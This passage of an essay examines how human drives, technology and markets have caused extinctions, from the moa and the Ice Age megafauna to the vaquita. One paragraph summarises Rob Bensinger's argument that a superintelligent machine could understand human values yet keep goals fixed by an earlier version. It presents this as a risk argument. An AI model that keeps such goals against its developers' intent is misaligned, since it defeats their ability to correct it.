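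Later modelling suggests that hunting would have had to be very limited for moa to survive. In *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence*, Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues simulated six species of moa and estimated that people took 4 to 6 percent of the birds and 2.5 to 12 percent of the eggs each year. Taking eggs slows the replacement of hunted birds, so each kind of harvest makes the other more damaging. In the simulations, moa survived only if people took no more than 1 percent of the birds a year and left at least half of New Zealand's land unhunted. In the University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand’s iconic moa* (2025), the lead researcher says such reserves would have been extremely difficult to set up, partly because the settlers relied on wild food, especially in the south.

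Sources disagree on whether all the moa species disappeared together. Perry's group found that they disappeared at about the same time, whatever their size. The University of Adelaide's *The Moa's legacy* (2024) reports that Mantell's moa, which bred especially slowly, disappeared within a century, while other species lasted longer in high, cold country. Besides hunting moa, the settlers put pressure on them by burning forest and bringing rats.

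People almost certainly caused the extinction, though. *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (2014) concludes that moa populations were large and stable until they suddenly disappeared. No ice age was ending at the time. According to *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, New Zealand is also the only place in the world where scientists believe they have fully reconstructed the bird life that existed before people came.

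Holdaway's group thinks the disappearance of moa contributed to a later fall in the South Island's human population. The early settlers' appetite had helped them raise children, but by hunting moa to extinction they left their descendants with less to eat.

### Losses on the continents

Large animals disappeared from most of the world's land over roughly the past 50,000 years. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of plant-eating land mammal with an average adult weight of at least a tonne. Forty-six of them had died out by the year 1000, including the mammoths, the giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. The 11 surviving species are three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two wild relatives of cattle. Very few mammal species under 10 kilograms died out on the continents in the same period.

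The timing and severity of the extinctions varied greatly from place to place. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) compiles figures for mammals heavier than 44 kilograms, counted by genus (a group of closely related species).

| Region | People arrived (years ago) | Main losses (years ago) | Share of genera lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Humans evolved there | No clear peak | 21% |
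| Eurasia | 48,000–40,000 (Europe) | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 (north) | 35% |
| North America | 20,000–12,000 | 13,500–11,500 | 72% |
| South America | 16,000–8,000 | 12,000–8,000 | 83% |
| Australia | 65,000–44,000 | 50,000–40,000 | 88% |

The losses were mildest where animals had lived longest with humans and their ancestors. African animals may have evolved ways of coping with human hunters, although Svenning and colleagues admit it is unclear what those were. Or the most vulnerable African species may have already died out before the period in the table.

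People spread through the Americas at about the time the last ice age was ending, so the dates of the extinctions there fit either hunting or climate change as the cause. Ground sloths help separate the two. The last ones on the American mainland died about 11,000 to 10,500 years ago, but Our World in Data cites evidence that sloths survived in the West Indies until about 4,500 years ago. The island sloths had lived through the same warming, and they disappeared at roughly the time people were settling the islands.

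Svenning and colleagues think climate had little to do with the extinctions anywhere. Earlier ice ages were just as severe, yet none of them removed large animals in this way. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many climate swings, before they vanished from both. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical places, and many could eat a wide range of plants. Tusks from the last thousand years of the American mastodon, an elephant relative, suggest that it was maturing younger, whereas a food shortage would be expected to delay maturity.

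The bias towards large animals is weaker evidence of hunting on its own, because large animals breed slowly and so recover slowly from any disaster, whether from hunting or drought. The bias is useful evidence mainly because it is new. Over the previous 66 million years, periods of rapid climate change did not wipe out large mammals more often than small ones.

Researchers can also estimate how large a population was at different times in the past from the DNA of one living animal. An animal inherits one copy of its genome from each parent. The smaller the population, the more recent the two copies' shared ancestor tends to be, and the less the copies differ. Different stretches of the genome go back to ancestors of different ages, so comparing the copies stretch by stretch gives estimates for different periods.

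Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) examined population trends in 139 surviving species of large mammal in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*. They found declines in 126 species, or 91 percent, with larger species declining more steeply. In their model of the overall trend, populations shrank by about 3 percent between a million and 50,000 years ago, and by a further 89 percent of the starting figure since then.

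They also tested whether climate could explain the fall. For each species, they fitted a model to temperature and rainfall between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago and used it to predict its later population. The predictions were good for about the first 25,000 years, then became steadily worse, and the real populations ended up far smaller than predicted. Of the 32 models they compared over the whole period, the best used only the date people arrived.

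This is good evidence that something new happened, but weaker evidence that people were responsible. A decline that began at about the time people arrived would produce a similar curve whatever its cause. The method also estimates effective population size, which can change when groups of animals stop interbreeding, even if the number of animals stays the same.

*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (Andermann, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) modelled the extinction of 351 mammal species over the past 126,000 years. Human population density predicted the number of surviving species over time with 96 percent accuracy. Global temperature was 64 percent accurate, barely better than the 59 percent from assuming a constant extinction rate. But human numbers and the extinction rate both mostly rose over this period, while temperature went up and down, so a close match was easier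 to get with human numbers. The regional dates are more persuasive, because extinction rates jumped between 65,000 and 44,000 years ago in Australia and between 21,000 and 11,000 years ago in North America, in each case overlapping with the arrival of people.

### People or climate

Researchers still disagree about what caused the extinctions on the continents. Stewart, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*, reviewed 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024. Of these, 82 named people as the main cause, 82 named climate and 71 proposed a combination. Most of the rest did not name a main cause.

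The answers varied with the discipline. In ecology journals, 36 percent of papers blamed people and 17 percent climate. In journals of Quaternary science, which studies the past 2.6 million years, 15 percent blamed people and 31 percent climate. Archaeologists were the most cautious, with 58 percent of their papers giving no main cause. Counting papers doesn't show who is right, but it does show that many researchers don't share the confidence of Svenning and colleagues, who are ecologists. Svenning is also an author of the genome study, so that study isn't an independent second opinion.

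Stewart and colleagues suggest that researchers in each discipline mostly read and cite their own literature. Archaeologists and Quaternary scientists also object that the global analyses favoured by ecologists rely on poor data. Some of the datasets contained errors. The last known fossil of a species is almost always older than its last living member, so a species can seem to have died out before people arrived when it was still alive at that time.

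Critics of the hunting explanation also point out that archaeologists have found few places where people clearly killed or butchered the extinct animals, and none in Australia. Defenders reply that they would expect this because few people lived there, bones rarely survive and the killing may not have lasted long. After decades of argument, researchers still disagree about how many kill sites to expect.

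Researchers also disagree about what early hunters ate. Some think they specialised in large animals, perhaps because they needed fat to make up for the limited amount of protein the human body can use. But remains from many sites show that people also ate plants, small game and fish. Critics take this as evidence against the idea that people hunted the large animals to extinction, but it may support the idea, because a varied diet would let hunters keep killing a rare animal without going hungry.

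The case that climate caused the extinctions is strongest in the far north. As the last ice age ended, forest replaced grassland in many places and wetlands spread, which broke up the habitat of animals adapted to cold, open country. Most papers on Eurasia and the Arctic that name a main cause name climate. According to a study that Our World in Data cites, mastodons had disappeared from the Arctic before people arrived. Svenning and colleagues answer that species routinely retreat and spread again as the climate changes, so a shrinking range needn't lead to extinction.

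Many researchers think people and climate acted together, and the herd arithmetic shows how they could have. When *r* is 5 percent and hunters take 4 percent of the herd a year, 2,000 animals remain. If a change in climate lowers *r* to 3.5 percent, the same hunting wipes the herd out. The herd would have survived either the hunting or the change in climate alone, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

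In *Quantifying the effects of climate change and human predation on the extinction*, Timmermann, Venugopal and Raia (2025) modelled how 2,178 mammal species, including humans, eat one another and compete for food across the globe. Large animals died out only in simulations that included human hunting. Warming sped up the losses by making key parts of Eurasia more suitable for people.

Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, gave climate a larger role. They used a model of about 2,000 species and concluded that the harsh climate at the height of the last ice age created the conditions for the decline, and that the spread of people was crucial in turning it into extinction. They describe the relative contributions of people and climate as still unresolved. Both results depend on how the models represent hunting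 and habitat. The first model's finding that nothing would have died out without hunters could be wrong if that model understates the damage that climate did.

The cause of extinctions on islands is much less disputed. Stewart and colleagues found that almost all studies of islands attribute the extinctions to people, while a few, mainly of Madagascar, propose a combination of causes. Researchers still disagree about how quickly the animals disappeared and whether hunting, fire or imported animals caused most of the extinctions. About three quarters of the known prehistoric bird extinctions happened on islands, according to *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* (Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby, 2026). Tomlinson and colleagues note that overexploitation by people contributed strongly to the loss of hundreds of bird species across Oceania.

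These cases are enough to support the historical premise of the human-to-species comparison, that many species died out because people were satisfying their own drives. That premise would still be true even if climate turned out to have killed every mammoth. Evidence from the continents matters more for judging how general the pattern is, and whether people could also exterminate widespread animals that had somewhere to retreat to.

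Lemoine and colleagues compared 426 birds that died out before 1500 with more than 10,000 living species and found that large size raised the risk of extinction on continents as well as on islands. They infer that the causes were similar in both places. This is plausible, but large birds would also be more vulnerable to threats other than hunting if they bred slowly.

Most researchers now accept that people contributed to the continental extinctions. It is less certain how many of the species would have survived without people, though probably some would have and others would not. Better dates would help. Around a third of Australia's extinct large animals have no dated remains, so nobody yet knows whether they were still alive when people arrived.

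## Extinctions since 1500 and the kinds of side effect

The people who exterminated the moa killed and ate the birds themselves. Most people who contribute to extinctions today never see the species. Someone who buys bread slightly increases demand for wheat. That demand raises what a farmer can earn from another field, so the farmer drains a marsh or pumps more water from a river. The shopper is driven by the same hunger as the moa hunters, but that hunger now affects animals through a market, and nobody involved needs to know that the animals exist.

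Freshwater molluscs are a good example. The first worldwide assessment of these animals by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) found that 44 percent of 5,586 species of clam, mussel and snail are at risk of extinction (Nitnaware 2026, *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*). The main threats are pollution and water extraction, particularly for farming.

### The record since 1500

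The IUCN Red List is the standard catalogue of how close species are to extinction. After the update of 3 December 2026, it covers 180,090 species, of which 50,633 (28 percent) are threatened, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). In October 2025 it covered 172,620 species, of which 48,646 (also 28 percent) were threatened, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). The number of threatened species rose by about 2,000 in those fourteen months, but assessors also added more than 7,000 species to the list, so the rise is weak evidence that species became more endangered. Assessors have covered less than a tenth of named species, and they didn't pick them at random.

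Recorded extinctions are far fewer. *A Portrait of Extinction*, redlist's analysis of IUCN's database before the December update, counts 951 extinct species, 806 of them animals and 145 plants. They include 267 snails and slugs, 164 birds and 96 mammals. The count is a minimum, because IUCN lists a species as extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died.

Reaching that point can take decades. *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (Fräßdorf, 2026) describes the additions of July 2026, which include four mouse-like Australian marsupials. The last known specimen of any of the four dates from 1965. The year a species is listed as extinct is therefore a poor guide to the year it died out. For example, 160 of the 164 extinct birds got their current listing in the 2020s because of a systematic review.

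Biologists measure extinction rates per million species-years. Ten thousand species observed for a century make a million species-years. Since 1500, birds and mammals have each had about 29 recorded extinctions per million species-years. The natural rate is between 0.1 and 1, according to estimates cited in *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe*, so both groups have been losing species at least 29 times as fast as they would have without people.

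The same paper gives a much higher range for the past 500 years, 150 to 260. This matches an estimate that Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine made in 2022 by extrapolating from land snails and slugs to all roughly 2 million known species. If they are right, between 150,000 and 260,000 species have already gone extinct, nearly all of them unrecorded. The estimate depends heavily on whether beetles and mosses have fared as badly as snails, many of which each lived on only one island.

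### What caused the losses

In 2019 IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, ranked the causes of damage to nature over the previous 50 years. Changes in how people use land and sea came first overall. Direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging, came second, followed by climate change, pollution and invasive species. In the oceans, however, direct exploitation came first.

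Kristen Saban and John Wiens ranked the causes of extinction differently in *Unpacking the extinction crisis* (2025), which covers 912 species lost over the past 500 years. According to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, invasive species on islands caused most of the losses, but habitat destruction is the biggest threat today.

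The two rankings don't contradict each other, because IPBES ranked damage of every kind, including the shrinking of forests and fish stocks that have lost no species. A count of extinctions gives most weight to places where many species have tiny ranges. Rats that reach a small island can wipe out a bird that lives nowhere else, whereas loggers could clear an equal area of Siberian forest without exterminating any species.

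Saban and Wiens also found that extinction rates in plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have fallen since, as Geographical reports. Conservation may partly explain the decline. Another likely reason is that the island species most vulnerable to rats and cats had already died out. If so, we can't use the decline to predict extinctions on the continents, where the main threat is different.

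### Whether this is a mass extinction

Each of the five known mass extinctions eliminated at least 75 percent of species, according to Wiens in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*. In 2023 the ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued that a sixth is under way. They counted the genera of land vertebrates lost since 1500, concluded that the losses were accelerating rapidly, and warned that the extinction was "destroying the conditions that make human life possible".

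Wiens and Saban repeated the count for all living things in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025). They found 102 extinct genera, which is 0.45 percent of the 22,760 that IUCN had assessed. More than half were birds or mammals, and 76 percent lived only on islands. The number of extinctions per century rose until the twentieth century, but the number per decade peaked between the 1870s and the 1900s and then declined.

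Some of the decline could be due to slow record-keeping, since biologists take years to declare a missing species extinct. Wiens and Saban checked for this by leaving out the 2010s, and the trend remained. When they added 37 genera that IUCN lists as possibly extinct, the peak stayed in the same place, but some decades from the 1960s to the 2000s also had fairly high rates. There is good evidence against rapid acceleration, but weaker evidence for a steep decline.

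By the 75 percent standard, nothing close to a mass extinction has happened yet. Even if every threatened species on the Red List died out, the loss would be less than 30 percent of those assessed. Defenders of the term mostly mean that a mass extinction will follow if present rates continue. At a constant 29 extinctions per million species-years, three quarters of species would be gone in about 48,000 years. At 150 to 260, it would take 5,000 to 9,000 years. The worst of the five mass extinctions, 252 million years ago, took roughly 60,000 years by one estimate, so any of these rates would be fast enough to cause a mass extinction if it continued.

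The dispute is therefore about whether one can extend past rates into the future. Wiens and Saban think this needs careful justification, because the rates come mostly from islands and from causes that matter less on the mainland. This is a fair objection to a forecast, but it doesn't show that mainland losses will stay low. Mongabay's *A slowdown not salvation* (2025) reports that Saban also objects to the asteroid comparison because it makes the problem seem insurmountable. How people react to the comparison has no bearing on whether it is accurate.

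### How the harm comes about

Some species die out because people want the animal itself. Sailors and islanders killed huge numbers of great auks, flightless seabirds that bred on a few North Atlantic islands, for their meat, oil and feathers. In 2019 Jessica Thomas and colleagues studied DNA from old auk remains and found no sign that the species was at risk before intensive hunting began. In June 1844 three men landed on Eldey, a rock off Iceland, and killed the last known breeding pair for a specimen dealer.

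Other animals die because people are trying to catch something else. The baiji, a dolphin of the Yangtze, got caught in nets and on hooks set for fish. Samuel Turvey and colleagues searched its whole range in the main river in late 2006 and found none. They concluded that the species was probably extinct and that accidental capture was most likely the main cause. IUCN still lists it as possibly extinct, and according to Wiens and Saban, its family is the only one with that status. Accidental capture has also brought the vaquita, a small Mexican porpoise, close to extinction.

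A species can also die out when people put its habitat to another use. The long-spine bream, a freshwater fish, lived in Lake Amik in Turkey and the Ghab wetlands in Syria. People drained both, largely to farm the land, and the bream disappeared. Fräßdorf gives several smaller cases. In one, a snail known from one site near Barcelona probably died out because of port building and construction for the 1992 Olympics.

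Finally, animals people bring with them can kill the local ones. Settlers took the giant African snail to French Polynesia for food. It escaped and ate crops, so in the 1970s officials released a predatory snail from Florida to control it. The predator ate the native *Partula* snails instead. The Red List lists 32 extinct species of *Partula*, more than for any other genus, and attributes the losses to introduced predators and habitat clearing. Introduced foxes and cats are among the main reasons Australia has lost more than 40 mammal species since Europeans settled there.

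The baiji, the bream and the *Partula* snails died out as a side effect in the strict sense, because nobody was trying to kill them. Hunters did mean to kill great auks and moa, though nobody wanted the birds to die out, least of all the people who lived off them. A few extinctions were closer to deliberate. Tasmania's government paid bounties for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers accused of killing sheep, and many farmers would have been glad if the species died out.

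The distinction matters because people who want an animal have some reason to keep the species alive. An auk hunter who spared the breeding birds could have gone on hunting, whereas a farmer draining Lake Amik would have gained nothing by sparing the bream and may not have known it was there. According to the human-to-species comparison, many species died out because people gave their survival little or no weight, and this describes the bream better than the moa.

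Many species suffer in more than one of these ways. People hunted the green turtle for soup, eggs and shell, and fishing nets caught it by accident. It is now recovering because conservationists have tackled both problems, according to the BBC's *Green turtle bounces back from brink in conservation 'win'*.

### When rarity raises the price

Hunters' interest in a future supply and the rising cost of finding the last animals may not protect a species. In *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (2006), Franck Courchamp and colleagues pointed out that scarcity can raise an animal's price as well as the cost of catching it, and they modelled hunting with a price that rises as the population falls.

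Suppose, with invented numbers, that *N* animals are left and that catching one costs 50,000/*N* dollars. The cost is $50 when there are 1,000 animals and $5,000 when there are 10. If buyers always pay $200, hunting stops being profitable at 250 animals. Now suppose that buyers pay extra for rarity, and the price is

200 + 40,000/*N*

Hunting then remains profitable until only 50 animals are left. If the 40,000 becomes 60,000, hunting is always profitable. The last ten animals would each sell for $6,200 and cost $5,000 to catch.

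A taste for rarity therefore removes the protection only if the premium grows at least as fast as the cost of the search and hunters kill the animals faster than the animals can reproduce. Courchamp and colleagues call the result an anthropogenic Allee effect, after the ecologist Warder Allee, who studied populations that do worse when they are sparse.

There is evidence that rarity can raise demand. In 2006 Bryan Stuart and colleagues reported that a turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti and a gecko from southern China became known as rarities in the pet trade after scientists named them. Prices reached $1,500 to $2,000 an animal. Collectors nearly wiped out the turtle in the wild and eliminated the gecko from the place where scientists had first found it. In an experiment by Agnès Gault and colleagues, people tasted two identical samples of caviar but were told that one came from a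 rarer species of sturgeon. Most preferred that sample.

The drive for status probably accounts for part of the premium on rare pets and luxury foods, since owning something that few others can afford displays wealth. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the tasters may have assumed that rare caviar is better. The model doesn't establish it either, because it works the same way whatever makes buyers pay more. A better test would be whether people still pay extra when nobody else will know what they bought.

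Demand for an animal can also rise for reasons other than rarity. According to Discover Magazine, the desert rain frog of Namibia and South Africa became popular as a pet after a video of one squeaking spread online, and its rarity played no obvious role. A rare species can also be in danger without fetching a high price, as the moa hunters showed. The great auk is close to an example of extinction by rarity value, because museums and collectors paid well for skins and eggs towards the end, but by then hunters had killed nearly all of the birds for meat, oil and feathers.

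### By whose standard extinction is a harm

How animals live and die is presumably what matters for them. Parreys' thermal snail lived only in a warm lake in Romania, which almost dried up in 2014 because people pumped out too much groundwater. The last one died in captivity in June 2016. Being the last can hardly have made its death worse for the snail. A species could disappear without any animal dying early, if too few young were born. Extinction also means that no later members of the species will live, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone.

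An extinction can deprive people of something they use or something they value for its own sake. Freshwater mussels filter algae and bacteria out of rivers, which benefits towns downstream. Wiens and Saban argue that the loss of a genus from a single island, though tragic, probably has little effect on such services worldwide. This is a reason to doubt that the extinctions so far endanger civilisation, but it is irrelevant to whether a species is worth keeping for its own sake.

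Natural selection would have spread a gene that made people spare moa only if its carriers had raised more children as a result.

Most of the human activities that caused extinctions were successes by the standard of inclusive fitness, although writers sometimes present extinctions as a sign that evolution's product has gone wrong. Draining marshes and clearing forests provided food for more children, and the human population grew about sixfold over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the two with the most recorded extinctions. An extinction counts as a failure by this standard only if it leaves people with fewer descendants, as may have happened on New Zealand's South Island after the moa died out. The bream's extinction was a failure by the standards of people who would have liked the fish to survive, though some of them probably eat food grown on drained land.

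The extinctions therefore support only the human-to-species comparison. The evidence for the evolution-to-human comparison is that people use contraception and drink diet cola, and that evidence would be just as strong if no species had ever died out.

### Drives, technology and institutions

Human drives have changed little in the past few centuries, but the harm people do to other species has varied greatly. Hunting of the sei whale, for example, peaked between the 1950s and the 1970s, when better technology made offshore whaling more efficient (Nitnaware, 2026, *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*). Countries then banned the hunting across most of the whale's range. The number of adults has risen from about 15,000 in the mid-1970s to about 45,000, though that may still be 50 to 70 percent below the 1956 level.

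Land animals have recovered in similar ways. Hunters had wiped out the wild Arabian oryx by the 1970s, but breeding programmes in several countries restored it, and more than 1,200 adults now live in the wild. In Europe, wolf numbers have grown by more than 1,800 percent since the 1960s and beaver numbers by more than 16,000 percent, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater tolerance. Attitudes to wolves changed too quickly for genetic evolution to be the cause.

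Institutions can also make things worse. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a business may profit by exterminating an animal even if it has no competitors and understands what it is doing. Suppose a company owns a stock of 10,000 whales, the most the sea can support, and each is worth $10,000 after costs. The stock can grow by at most 5 percent a year, and money in the bank earns 8 percent. Killing all the whales and banking the $100 million brings in $8 million a year. If the company instead wanted the largest yearly catch it could sustain, it would kill half the whales at once, bank $50 million, and then take the 125 whales a year that the remaining 5,000 can replace. That brings in $5.25 million a year. Keeping fewer than 5,000 whales would bring in more, but always less than $8 million.

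In this example the whales die out because they breed more slowly than money grows in the bank. If the last ones cost much more to catch, the company might stop sooner. People's wish for wealth contributes, but it would be just as strong if the bank paid 1 percent, and the company would then earn more by keeping the whales.

Human drives contributed to these extinctions, as did markets and machines. The moa hunters had neither markets nor machines, yet they exterminated nine species in less than two centuries. Nobody would have built a whaling ship without a demand for food or oil. Drives explain why people keep taking wild species, while technology affects how many they can take and institutions affect where they stop. Because these causes work together, we can't assign each a percentage of the blame, but we can ask what would have changed the outcome, such as a rule in the case of the sei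 whale.

Such successes are still a minority. The University of Cambridge's *Conservation success stories* describes a study in which six times as many species were declining as improving.

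## Why knowing about the harm does not remove it

In 1858 the British naturalists Alfred Newton and John Wolley went to Iceland to look for great auks. They saw none but interviewed men who had taken part in the last hunts. Newton later argued that people could drive a species extinct by killing too many of its members. He campaigned for a closed season for seabirds, and Parliament passed a law in 1869. Species are still dying out today, even though far more people know about extinction.

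People who know that something they do is harmful may keep doing it for several reasons, which need different remedies. Some don't care about the harm. Others care but still feel the urge that causes it. Still others would gladly stop, but if they stopped alone, they would give up a lot and prevent very little harm.

### Learning what a drive was for

Anyone who has taken a biology course knows that sexual desire spread because it led to children, yet hardly anyone responds by trying to have as many children as possible. Nate Soares asks readers to imagine evolution protesting that it had really wanted people to stick to their genes. He thinks people wouldn't particularly care. He adds that evolution isn't coherent enough to make such a protest, since nobody could say whether it had wanted lots of descendants or lots of copies of the genome. Selection favours heritable traits and not molecules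 as such, which partly settles what evolution "wanted", but a clearer answer would hardly make people more likely to go along with it.

New information usually changes what people do by showing them how to get something they already want. Someone who learns that a mushroom is poisonous leaves it alone because they want to live. A parent who learns that love for children evolved because it helped spread genes has no reason to act differently, because they never loved their child as a way of spreading genes.

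David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act and only shows people how to get what they want. Some philosophers disagree and think that recognising a duty can alone motivate a person. Even they needn't expect people to adopt natural selection's criterion, inclusive fitness, because nobody has a duty to maximise it.

Knowledge can even weaken the link between a drive and the effect that made it spread. The sex drive spread because it led to children, but once biologists understood how hormones control ovulation, chemists could make pills that prevent it. Many people already wanted sex without having a baby, and understanding reproduction helped them get it.

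Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, made the same point about machines in an essay about a genie. A man asks a superintelligent machine to fulfil his values, and the result is a disaster. Bensinger argues that the machine understood the man perfectly well but had other goals. He rejects the explanations the man considers, which are that it was too stupid to understand him, that it was too weak to do as he asked, or that it hated him.

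Bensinger was responding to Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine would have to be very confused to think that "maximize human pleasure" meant putting everyone on a dopamine drip, and that a machine so confused would never become powerful enough to be dangerous. Bensinger replied that the machine could understand what people meant and still have the wrong goals. Its goals would come from an earlier, much less capable version, written when its programmers understood human values poorly. The machine would later understand those values better than they did, but this would give it no reason to replace the goals it already had.

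The programmers might try to avoid this by telling the early version to adopt the right values once it was clever enough to work them out. But they would also have to give it a way to recognise those values, and if their description were slightly wrong, the machine would adopt the wrong values. A later commenter objected that Bensinger had assumed hand-written goals, which language models don't have.

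Indifference explains why people neglect their genetic fitness better than it explains why they cause extinctions. The people who drained Lake Amik may not have cared about the long-spine bream, but many people do care whether other species survive, and someone who doesn't care about their own genetic fitness may still give money to save a porpoise.

### When appetite outlasts judgement

In the model of why selection produced likings, a built-in liking adds a fixed amount to an individual's estimate of what an action is worth. Someone who learns that a food is bad for them lowers the estimate, but the liking does not change. Samuelson and Swinkels extend the model to explain why people find it hardest to follow their judgement when the food is in front of them.

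A hunter might have to decide whether to go out and get a steak, or whether to eat one that is already there. If herds and hunting conditions changed quickly in the ancestral past, in ways people could see for themselves, then a hunter who thought a trip too dangerous would often have been right. He would have been a worse judge of the risk of famine, because years of plenty could mislead him. It would therefore help if people's judgement controlled whether they hunted but had less control over whether they ate.

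A liking for steak strong enough to stop people passing up meals they need would also make them go hunting when they shouldn't. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that natural selection could avoid this by combining a moderate liking for steak with a separate displeasure at leaving a visible steak uneaten. A hunter who stays at home doesn't feel the displeasure, because he sees no steak.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the liking is worth 0.02 and the displeasure 0.08, on a scale where surviving to reproduce is worth 1. The hunter goes out unless he thinks the hunt would lower his chance of surviving to reproduce by more than 2 percentage points. Once the steak is in front of him, he eats it unless he thinks eating it would lower that chance by more than 10 points. If he thinks each would lower it by 5 points, he calls off the hunt but eats the steak. His judgement affects both decisions,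 but he has to expect much more harm to leave the steak than to call off the hunt.

The same arrangement explains why people hide food from themselves. For someone who wants to save their appetite for dinner, the best outcome is to have no cashews in sight, the next best is to eat them, and the worst is to look at them without eating any. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to parents on a family outing who avoid ice cream parlours, even if they intend to refuse ice cream, because refusing would make the children miserable. They also point out that resisting gets harder at each stage, from buying the food to serving it to eating it, so what a person knows is most useful when they are shopping.

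People now have much better evidence about food than their ancestors did, but they have to overcome the same displeasure to follow a warning based on decades of medical research as to follow a hunch.

If so, changing appetite should work better than adding information. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (2021), John Wilding and colleagues reported a trial that fits this prediction. They randomly assigned 1,961 adults to weekly injections of either a placebo or semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite. Both groups had counselling every four weeks, a diet that supplied 500 fewer calories a day than they used, and advice to exercise for 150 minutes a week. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost an average of 14.9 percent of their weight, and the placebo group had lost 2.4 percent. In a smaller trial where people could eat as much lunch as they liked, those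 on semaglutide ate 35 percent less than those on a placebo.

Wilding's trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how much the advice achieved. It also recruited only people who had already tried and failed to lose weight by dieting, and advice might do more for others. The drug's manufacturer paid for the trial. Still, both groups had the same counselling, so what they knew can't explain the large difference in weight loss between them.

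Wilding and colleagues followed 327 of the participants for a year after the injections stopped. Those who had taken semaglutide regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost. They presumably still remembered the advice, but the counselling had also stopped, so the follow-up separates the effects of the drug and the support less cleanly than the trial did.

Information sometimes does change behaviour on a large scale. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12 percent did in 2022. Higher taxes and indoor smoking bans contributed, and it is hard to say how far smoking would have fallen without them. But few voters would have accepted those measures if they hadn't known about the cancer risk.

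Temptation probably accounts for only a small share of extinctions. A collector may struggle to resist a rare turtle, but a farmer who drains a marsh is usually earning a living and would lose income by leaving the marsh alone.

### Ten boats

Suppose ten boats fish the same bay, and each crew can take one more haul than the fish can replace. The extra haul earns its boat 10, but it leaves fewer fish to breed, which reduces the fleet's later earnings by 30, or 3 for each boat. The boat that takes the haul therefore gains 10 − 3 = 7. If all ten boats do this, each earns 10 and loses 30, so each is 20 worse off than if none had.

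Every skipper can know all of this and still take the haul. If the other nine hold back, a skipper gets 7 by taking it and 0 by holding back too. If the other nine all take it, the skipper loses 20 by taking it too and 27 by holding back. Either way, taking the haul is better by 7. The skippers already understand the harm, so a lecture on fish biology wouldn't change these figures.

The number of boats matters a great deal. With *n* boats, the gain from taking the haul is

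10 − 30/*n*

A sole owner would lose 20 by taking the fish, so would leave it alone. With two boats, an owner who takes it still loses 5. With four, that owner gains 2.5, and with a hundred the gain is 9.7, because nearly all of the loss falls on other people.

Either of two changes would stop the skippers from taking the extra haul. The first is for each skipper to give the other crews' losses a little over a quarter of the weight of their own crew's. The nine other crews lose 27 in total, and 27 × 0.26 is just over the 7 that the skipper gains, so the haul would no longer seem worth taking. The second is a fine, which would work if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it came to more than 7. The fine would have to be more than 70 if inspectors caught one extra haul in ten, or more than 14 if they caught half.

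Sometimes warning people makes matters worse. In 2013 Kiribati, an island country in the central Pacific, announced that it would close a large area of sea to commercial fishing from the start of 2015. In *The blue paradox*, Grant McDermott and colleagues (2019) compared fishing there with fishing in a similar area nearby and found that crews more than doubled their fishing effort before the closure. The crews knew they would soon lose access to any fish they left.

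The ten skippers in the bay bear the losses themselves, so they would all vote for a rule that stopped everyone. They would have less reason to vote for a rule that protected an animal they caught only by accident.

### The vaquita

The vaquita is a porpoise about a metre and a half long that lives only in Mexico's northern Gulf of California. It drowns in gillnets, curtains of mesh that people set for shrimp and fish. One of these fish, the totoaba, grows to about the size of the vaquita, and buyers in China pay very high prices for its swim bladder.

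Mexico banned fishing for totoaba in 1975 and made the upper Gulf of California a nature reserve in 1993. A 1997 survey put the number of vaquitas at 567, according to Scientific American. In 2000 Caterina D'Agrosa and colleagues estimated that boats from a single port were killing about 39 a year, or nearly 7 percent of the population. Vaquitas, like other porpoises, can increase by only about 4 percent a year, so those deaths alone were enough to wipe the species out.

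Mexico's government set up a vaquita refuge in 2005. In 2015 it banned most gillnets for two years and paid fishers to stay ashore, and in 2017 it made the ban permanent. But the trade in totoaba bladders had grown, and vaquita numbers had already fallen by an estimated 80 percent between 2011 and 2015, according to computer models. In 2019 an international committee of scientists estimated that ten were left and asked Mexico's president for "zero tolerance" of gillnets in the upper gulf, as Mexico News Daily's *Scientists estimate just 10 vaquita porpoises remain, urge gillnet ban* reports. In 2023 the International Whaling Commission issued its first extinction alert, for the vaquita.

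Fishing crews knew that their nets were illegal and that vaquitas were dying in them. But a crew could earn more from a few totoaba swim bladders than from months of legal fishing, and if it stayed in port, it left the totoaba for other crews to catch. A crew faced no penalty for a vaquita's death unless an inspector saw it.

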